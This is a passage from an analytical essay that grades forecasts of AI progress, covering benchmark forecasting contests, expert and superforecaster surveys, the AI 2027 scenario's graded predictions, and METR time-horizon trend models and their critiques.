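### Have short-range forecasts improved?

One way to compare the contests is to divide the gain forecasters expected by the gain that occurred. A result of 100% means they predicted the gain correctly, and a lower result means they expected too little.

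| Forecast | Expected gain | Actual gain | Expected as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind, 2022 | 5.8 points | 43.4 points | 13% |
| MMLU, Hypermind, 2022 | 7.3 points | 17.7 points | 41% |
| MMLU, Hypermind, 2023 | 5.0 points | 18.9 points | 26% |
| Cybench, AI Digest, 2025 | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
| OSWorld, AI Digest, 2025 | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |
| FrontierMath, AI Digest, 2025 | 16 points | 16.7 points | 96% |
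| SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest, 2025 | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 177% |

The 2025 forecasts were clearly better, and their errors no longer all ran in the same direction. I am cautious about calling this learning, because different people made the forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters mostly had experience with geopolitics, and its software limited how wide a range they could enter. Nearly three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030. Forecasters who expect such fast progress will look accurate in any year when AI improves quickly. Also, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were already making good one-year forecasts in 2022, when Hypermind's forecasters were still far off.

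The results for 2026 are incomplete and mixed. Cotra's January forecast for the longest time horizon looked too low within two months. On Metaculus, 118 people forecast how many problems from a list of open mathematical questions AI would have solved by 1 May (*How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems index show*). The answer was one or fewer, which the crowd had considered the most likely result, with about a 37% chance of two or more. That low count was not a sign of slow progress, given the open questions that AI agents had settled by August.

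The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. By its own grading, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

### When would AI forecast as well as people?

Extending the trend worked well for predicting AI's own forecasting ability. The statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in scores on their benchmark, ForecastBench, and projected late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

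In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so AI systems are still being compared with forecasts people made then. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

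Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions in a live contest. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had been ahead by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

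So Bastani and colleagues' date looks about right, and Silver's is almost certainly too late. Extending a trend should work well for this kind of question, since scores on the benchmark had already been improving steadily.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters, according to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

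One of LEAP's questions has effectively been answered much sooner than most of the experts would have guessed. *Wave 2* (2025) asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, and released it.

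A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with an early success, but a constant yearly chance would put only about 7% on the first fourteen months, and anyone who expected AI to improve over time should have put even less on them. The early success is evidence against giving the first years such a low probability, though one event can't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

In June 2026 the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the first results from asking the panel the same question again, about a year after the original. Repeating a question lets an auditor compare the same people's forecasts at different dates, whereas earlier surveys of AI researchers offer only separate rounds.

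### What surveys of AI researchers measure

The best-known of those surveys are by Grace and colleagues, who define outperforming humans as doing every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the median dates from two successive rounds, as Sarma and colleagues report them.

| Round | Better than humans at every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
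| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for full automation moved much further than the date for machines that outperform humans, but the two waits shrank by similar proportions. The wait for machines that outperform humans fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, or by 35%. The researchers seem to have shortened both by about a third, as people might if they had a general impression that AI was moving faster. A specific new fact about robots, for example, would probably have shortened one wait by a larger proportion than the other.

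Sarma and colleagues report that presenting the same question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole shift between rounds a year apart. That shift is informative only if both rounds asked the question the same way. In the 2023 survey, switching from one level to the other moves the median by 69 years. Slow adoption by employers explains part of that gap, but 69 years is a very long time to leave cheaper and better workers unused, so I suspect many respondents hadn't reconciled their two answers.

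Superforecasters gave similar dates when the first of these surveys took place. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the domain experts gave 9%.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 round the most recent large survey of its kind. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* didn't publish that survey until October 2025, so the publication date makes the answers look two years newer than they are.

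### Which assumptions did forecasters write down?

Few forecasters explain their forecasts. On the AI Digest question about revenue, 317 people gave a number and 33 gave a reason. Hypermind's question pages from 2021 contain very little reasoning. Most accounts of what forecasters assumed are therefore reconstructions by people who already knew the result.

The 2021 forecasters expected gains on MATH to get larger. They forecast scores of 12.7%, then about 21%, 31% and 52%, which doesn't fit well with an assumption of steady gains in percentage points. Using a different scale wouldn't have made their forecasts accurate. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at the ends and fast in the middle, so it makes more sense to measure progress by the odds of a right answer. The forecasters expected those odds to double in the first year, but the odds rose almost 14-fold.

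Some of the 2025 respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they believed the benchmark was on the steep part of its S-curve. They argued that scores would quickly approach 90%, but the best score reached 80.9%.

The claim that forecasters assumed no new training method would arrive is also mostly an inference. The best evidence comes from FrontierMath forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement, because they answer the same question. The earlier forecasts were much too low, as one would expect if forecasters hadn't allowed for how much reasoning models would improve. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor reaches the same conclusion about a 2023 forecast that AI would still fail at certain simple word puzzles in 2025. Taylor marks the forecast as false and blames an underestimate of progress, "especially from reasoning models", though Taylor made this diagnosis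 in hindsight.

According to Scientific American (2025), three people at OpenAI decided only a few months before the 2025 Olympiad to try training a model that could reason for hours. Forecasters in 2022 couldn't have listed that as a source of progress, but they could have allowed for unknown methods by setting the median above the sum of the improvements they did list, as Steinhardt did for MATH.

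The best-documented wrong assumption is that hard tests would stay hard. Epoch AI found that many of the several dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts pointed to the difficulty of the tasks without extending the existing trend. On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents wrote that using a computer required AI to understand images, which language models did badly. Epoch AI thinks they overrated this obstacle, because a program can do much of the test without looking at the screen.

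Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, similarly wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He doubted they were the right tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdraws this view because AI has now solved important open problems in mathematics.

Many of the Cybench respondents also wrote that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test, because regulators and the public might take them as a sign of danger. Companies published them anyway. This mistake alone could have made a respondent's forecast too low, even if they were right about how good the models would be.

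## Which assumptions made some forecasts too fast?

Most of the failed benchmark forecasts underestimated AI progress, but other forecasts overestimated it. One of the best known came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

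The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that his forecast was only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His advice also assumed that a program that does well on a test of reading scans can do a radiologist's job. The Vancouver Workload Utilization Evaluation Study (2013) found that radiologists at three hospitals spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If software had taken over all of that work, the hospitals could have treated the same number of patients with 36% fewer hours of radiologists' time. A 56% rise in the number of patients would then have brought those hours back to their original level.

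### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions, and in early 2026 its authors graded the ones for 2025.

They concluded in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairs to real software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. (Respondents to the 2025 benchmark survey overestimated the same test.)

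| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Growth in computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind pace |

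The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging over categories gives 58–66%, while averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives higher figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The authors preferred the lower figure because they were much less sure what a given amount of compute would achieve than how much companies would have.

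At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With compute and staff also expected to grow more slowly in future, it would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI's effect on research fell short of the forecast partly because the scenario overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. METR later ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. After the starting figure was corrected, the estimated speed-up at the end of 2025 was close to what the scenario had originally assumed for its start.

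### A curve that reaches infinity

One of the models behind the scenario extended the trend in time horizons until AI could replace the best human programmers. It gave substantial weight to accelerating growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so the time horizon reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that date is 45 months after the start.

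| Months from the start | A doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 18 | 16-fold | 29-fold |
| 36 | 256-fold | About 40,000-fold |
| 45 | 1,024-fold | Infinite |

The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence interval for a single model often extends a factor of two in both directions. The gap between the curves is still smaller than that after eighteen months, but it exceeds 150-fold by three years.

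In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. He drew several different curves through METR's data that fitted about equally well but gave very different dates. He also objected that, with the model's median settings, the accelerating curve implied that AI would later go from tasks that take a thousand years of human work to tasks that take ten thousand years in about five weeks. Nobody could train a much better AI system in that time, and the five weeks didn't include any speed-up from AI doing research, which the model counted separately.

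The argument for acceleration is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, whereas going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may require learning to plan. Titotal replied that people manage very long projects by learning as they go, and that an AI system would need new training to do the same.

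Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted that titotal had found several mistakes and paid him a $500 reward. They denied that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion, that there was a serious chance of AI outperforming the best programmers by 2027. They thought their forecast was still the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one. Lifland agreed that having so many adjustable settings was a reason to distrust the forecast, and said he had probably unintentionally chosen some of them to suit his existing beliefs.

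That reply supports 2027 only as a possible date, and the critique had done little to rule it out, since a few years of data fit both 2027 and much later dates. But the data gave no particular support to the accelerating curve, so the probability assigned to 2027 came mostly from the authors' judgement.

*AI 2027*'s authors had also shared a graph in which the accelerating line was mistakenly drawn steeper than their model's central path to 2027. AI Futures Project's grading found that time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace of the misdrawn line, but at 104% of the pace of the correct one. On this measure, the model wasn't too fast in 2025, though anyone who judged it by the graph would have thought it was.

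### How fast do time horizons grow?

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon by paying skilled people to attempt a set of software tasks and recording how long they take. It then runs the agent on each task several times, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

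METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but growth in recent years looked faster. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Vintage | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
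|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. After two years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than nine.

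The implied growth depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. For models since 2024, switching to the new tasks raised it from 10-fold to 17-fold a year, although the AI systems were mostly the same. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Other choices affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that this changed the doubling time by at most 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves a forecast date by only about four months, whereas an error in the doubling time matters more because it compounds.

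The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in between was probably due to the small difference in difficulty among tasks under 30 minutes. That can't explain the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes.

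Growth over the following year seems to have fallen between the two rates. In November 2025 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's revised tasks. At 3.3-fold growth, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 18 hours, and at tenfold growth, about 53 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. That implies roughly fivefold growth, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. The result is also close to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, which she had judged too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

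Growth has clearly sped up, but the shorter doubling time could reflect a one-time speedup rather than steady acceleration. Developers began training models to reason around 2024, and reinforcement learning then took a rapidly growing share of their compute. The share can't keep growing that fast once it is large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, and that these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. A one-time speedup and steady acceleration fit the data about equally well, so it is still unclear whether the accelerating curve that titotal criticised was the right choice.

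### Will the curve level off?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons at that time were between 94 minutes (o3, released in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, released in July), so the implied ceiling was about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR had already published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the paper's data stopped at a slightly earlier model. The Opus 4.5 estimate was very uncertain, with an interval that began below two hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 came eleven days after the paper, and its entire interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was above the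 ceiling.

Ge and colleagues preferred the S-curve partly because of how they measured the fit. They compared errors in minutes, which gave the S-curve a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But an error of ten minutes is small for a model with a three-hour horizon and enormous for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. Measuring in minutes therefore makes the shape of the curve depend mostly on the newest models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

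Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. A series of such curves can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off whenever an old one levels off. This model agreed with METR's trend until about July 2026 and then predicted a plateau, but Kinniment and colleagues had found no plateau by November.

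METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the date was fragile because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and later data don't refute that. Under their model, a forecast of continued growth is a forecast that another breakthrough will arrive in time, and METR's data can't show whether one will.

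### Would slower growth in compute slow AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, based a slower forecast on a cause instead of a curve. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, it follows that:

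future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose roughly in a straight line with compute in each family, but levelled off slightly at the highest compute. They call this evidence limited because it covers only two families.

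They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. If the time horizon is defined by an 80% chance of success at a task, the delay was seven years.

The slowdown hasn't begun, so nobody can test the delay yet, but the 2029 date already looks late. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2028 if horizons doubled every seven months, and around September 2027 if they doubled every 3.6 months. It would take until 2033 only if the doubling time lengthened to about two and a half years.

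Recent growth offers a partial test of the rule. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at almost the same rate. Tenfold growth in horizons should therefore need roughly tenfold growth in compute, but OpenAI's total compute has grown only about fourfold a year. The rule fits better with the fivefold growth in horizons from the rough comparison above, so whether it passes depends on which tasks are used to measure horizons.

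Whitfill and colleagues state that their model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. The forecasters who expect AI to outperform the best researchers in 2027 mostly disagree with them about this assumption.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of an employee's work, because the employee knows the project and most work isn't scored automatically. Kinniment and colleagues' update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

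In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between tests and real work. From data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, he estimated that AI completed tasks of about 12 minutes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and tasks of about 9 minutes at Google. He compared these lengths with the best METR horizon on 1 September 2026, estimated at 26.7 hours, and concluded that forecasts built on METR's trend were too high by a factor of more than 100.

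The true gap is probably smaller. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, not from METR's measurements. METR's later figure of up to 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, and horizons at 80% are typically four to six times shorter. That would put the 80% horizon at about five to seven hours, or 25 to 35 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the tasks at OpenAI may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

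A 25-fold gap would still matter for forecasts of when research will be automated. If real work stays a fixed factor behind the tests, that gap means a delay of 4.6 doublings, or about seventeen months at the current rate. The delay would be longer if, as Naam argues, the gap is growing. Forecasts about radiologists had the same problem, but forecasters now have some data on the job.

### Dates that moved both ways

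The AI Futures Project's own dates have moved in both directions since 2025.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding, in the scenario | Early 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo); early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
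| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

Timelines lengthened in 2025, when progress looked slower. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and METR gave it a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by then. He shifted his timelines after the result fell short of that (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong forum discussion, called the result strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*.

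In January 2026 METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, to 3 hours and 34 minutes. The curve also changed later, and the commenter seems to have used the misdrawn graph. The horizon was still well short of 8 hours, so Greenblatt was right to doubt the fastest forecasts, but progress in 2025 had been faster than it looked. Like Keilman's demographers, forecasters could not tell a temporary slowdown from a trend.

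In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier again, citing METR's new tasks and newly tested models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At steady growth, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by six to nine months, up to half of the total shift of about a year and a half. As in the rerun of Davidson's model, much of the revision came from a judgement about how capable an AI would need to be.

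By August the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

### Good updating or overreaction?

The November revision relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used a factor of 1.7 for AI's contribution, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation for METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4.

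AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. When the scenario was graded less than a year before that, AI's contribution to research was one of its overestimates.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
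| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's earlier model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use METR's estimate or data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early.

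The forecasters had to trust METR a great deal to believe the speed-up it reported. Their most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large a 4% chance. As a rough calculation, suppose METR would report one 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Its report should then raise the probability to only about 23%, so someone who believed the model would have concluded that METR was probably wrong.

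Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model was wrong. That was reasonable, since they had described large weaknesses in its approach in August, and a 4% estimate from a model with a doubtful structure is weak evidence. They also had other reasons to expect earlier dates. Their April and August revisions had gone in the same direction, which suggests that they had been updating too slowly.

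The size of the revision is harder to defend because it rests largely on one estimate for one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the lower end of METR's range, AI's speed-up is only about 1.2-fold, well below the 1.7-fold that Lifland and colleagues used. They published five days after METR and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The public evidence supports earlier dates than the August ones, but it doesn't show that 2027 is more likely than not.

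Other forecasters saw the same news and kept much later dates. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the 2022 study of algorithmic progress in computer vision, debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a year earlier than Erdil's cutoff.

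These forecasts can soon be tested, but one outcome would be stronger evidence than the other. If such AI arrives before 2028, then using the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, the evidence will favour their forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Erdil's by no more than 2 to 1, because a forecaster who expected it in 2027 could reasonably still expect it in 2028.

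## How long did the wrong assumptions last, and why?

Forecasters dropped some wrong assumptions within months and kept others for years. If the original authors never published a revision, the durations below end when someone else first published one.

### Five assumptions

METR published its seven-month doubling time for time horizons in March 2025. By August, Greenblatt was extrapolating from about five and a half months (170 days), and in January 2026 METR's revision found 89 to 131 days for recent models. The seven-month assumption therefore lasted five to ten months, depending on when the evidence against it first appeared. AI Futures Project shortened its estimate in April partly after looking again at old data, so some of the evidence had been public for a while.

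Other people were still using the old rate in 2025. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a lecture at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, used it to predict that in early 2027 AI would have an even chance of completing a full day's intellectual work. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about a year earlier, in February 2026.

The forecasters in Hypermind's benchmark contest started from the latest score each time but didn't raise the pace of progress they expected, much as the IEA did with solar power. By June 2022, the best MMLU score had risen more than twice as much as they had expected, yet they lowered the gain they expected for the following year. Their wrong assumption about the pace of progress on MMLU lasted at least a year.

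Even people who extended the trend often predicted too little progress. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged those figures too low, along with most other forecasts from the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The people who had been too optimistic were mainly leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated progress only slightly.

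For data, the lag was thirteen months, from the main experiments on repeated text to Epoch AI's new estimate of when text would run out. Epoch AI's researchers only had to revise the date, because they had never thought a shortage was likely to stop AI progress.

The lag is hardest to measure for the spending limit. GPT-3's low cost in May 2020 was early evidence against Carey's projection of rapidly rising costs, but weak evidence because it was only one model. In 2022, Epoch AI redid the calculation with slower growth, while Lohn and Musser repeated the old trend. That August, a reader commenting on Cotra's update of her timelines still wondered whether growth in compute would hit a limit before 2026. Compute kept growing until at least mid-2025. In February 2026, AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute to slow, a milder claim that may well be right.

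| Assumption | First contrary evidence | First revision by the authors | First revision by others | Latest prominent use found | Persistence lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve slowly | December 2022 (hints from May 2020) | None found | 2022 (Hobbhahn, by judgement); 2025 (Crox, in the model) | 2025, in Davidson's interactive model | 2–3 years, to Crox's rerun |
| A spending limit is near | May 2020 (uncertain) | None found | 2022 (Epoch AI) | 2022 (Lohn and Musser) | About 2 years |
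| A shortage of text will stop progress | May 2023 | June 2024 (the date only) | None found before the authors' own | August 2026 (爱范儿) | 13 months |
| Benchmark scores rise at a steady pace | June 2022 | July 2022, but too small | 2022 (Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd) | March 2025 (Todd) | At least 1 year, for MMLU |
| Time horizons double every seven months | August 2025 or earlier | January 2026 | August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 2025 (CBMM) | 5–10 months |

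The time-horizon lag is short partly because the assumption is recent. METR published its rate only ten months before revising it. Each new model also provides another measurement of the time horizon, whereas measuring algorithmic progress takes a research project.

### Algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2026

In the model she posted in September 2020, Cotra assumed slower progress than her main source, a May 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, had found for image recognition. The paper also found faster progress for some language models and game-playing systems, as a commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out. Cotra had given reasons for assuming a slower rate, so it was arguable whether this evidence counted against her assumption.

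Others began to doubt the rate in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. A commenter on Cotra's update had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data suggested a halving time of about a year. In December, Erdil and Besiroglu published their estimate of nine months for image recognition.

Davidson's model came out in June 2023, six months after that study, and still used an algorithmic improvement rate of only 24–30% a year, which implies a halving time of about three years. The delay is understandable because a model with dozens of parameters takes a long time to build, and the new study again covered only images.

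Davidson's slower rate became much harder to justify in March 2024, when Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. Even the slowest rate in their very wide interval was faster than Davidson's. Crox put the faster rate into the forecasting model in 2025.

| Evidence that starts the clock | Lag to the 2025 rerun |
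|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, May 2020 | About 5 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, December 2022 | 2–3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 10–21 months |

December 2022 is the fairest date to start counting from, because by then a second study had found a rate well above the one the models used. Neither Cotra nor Davidson appears to have published a version of their model with the faster rate. The rerun drew little attention at first, but Scott Alexander's post-mortem in February 2026 relied heavily on it.

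### What Cotra changed in 2022

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022 by changing other inputs. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and her median moved from about 2050 to 2040. A summary on stafforini.com also lists a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The change for 2036 roughly tripled the odds ((0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.05). To justify this, what she had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if such AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

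| Input | 2020 model | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must do to be transformative | Almost everything a remote worker can do | Most tasks in AI research and engineering |
| Length of training horizons | Median of several hours | More weight on horizons of about a second |
| Computation per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | Almost 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Growth in spending and research | Fixed trends | Responds to investment and to help from AI |
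| Training data for *N* parameters | Rises with *N*^0.8 | Rises with *N* |
| Measured rate of algorithmic progress | Halving every 2–3.5 years | No new figure |

Cotra listed the lower bar for transformative AI as the most important change. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI that sped up their work tenfold would cut the remaining time to one year. She had also assumed that transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, which might require very long training horizons. AI that only had to speed up AI research probably wouldn't need that ability.

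She therefore gave significant weight to simply training a much larger language model. Her original short-horizon hypothesis covered horizons from one to 1,000 seconds, averaging about 32 seconds on a logarithmic scale. A language model's horizon is about one second, so using that instead cuts the required compute about 32-fold.

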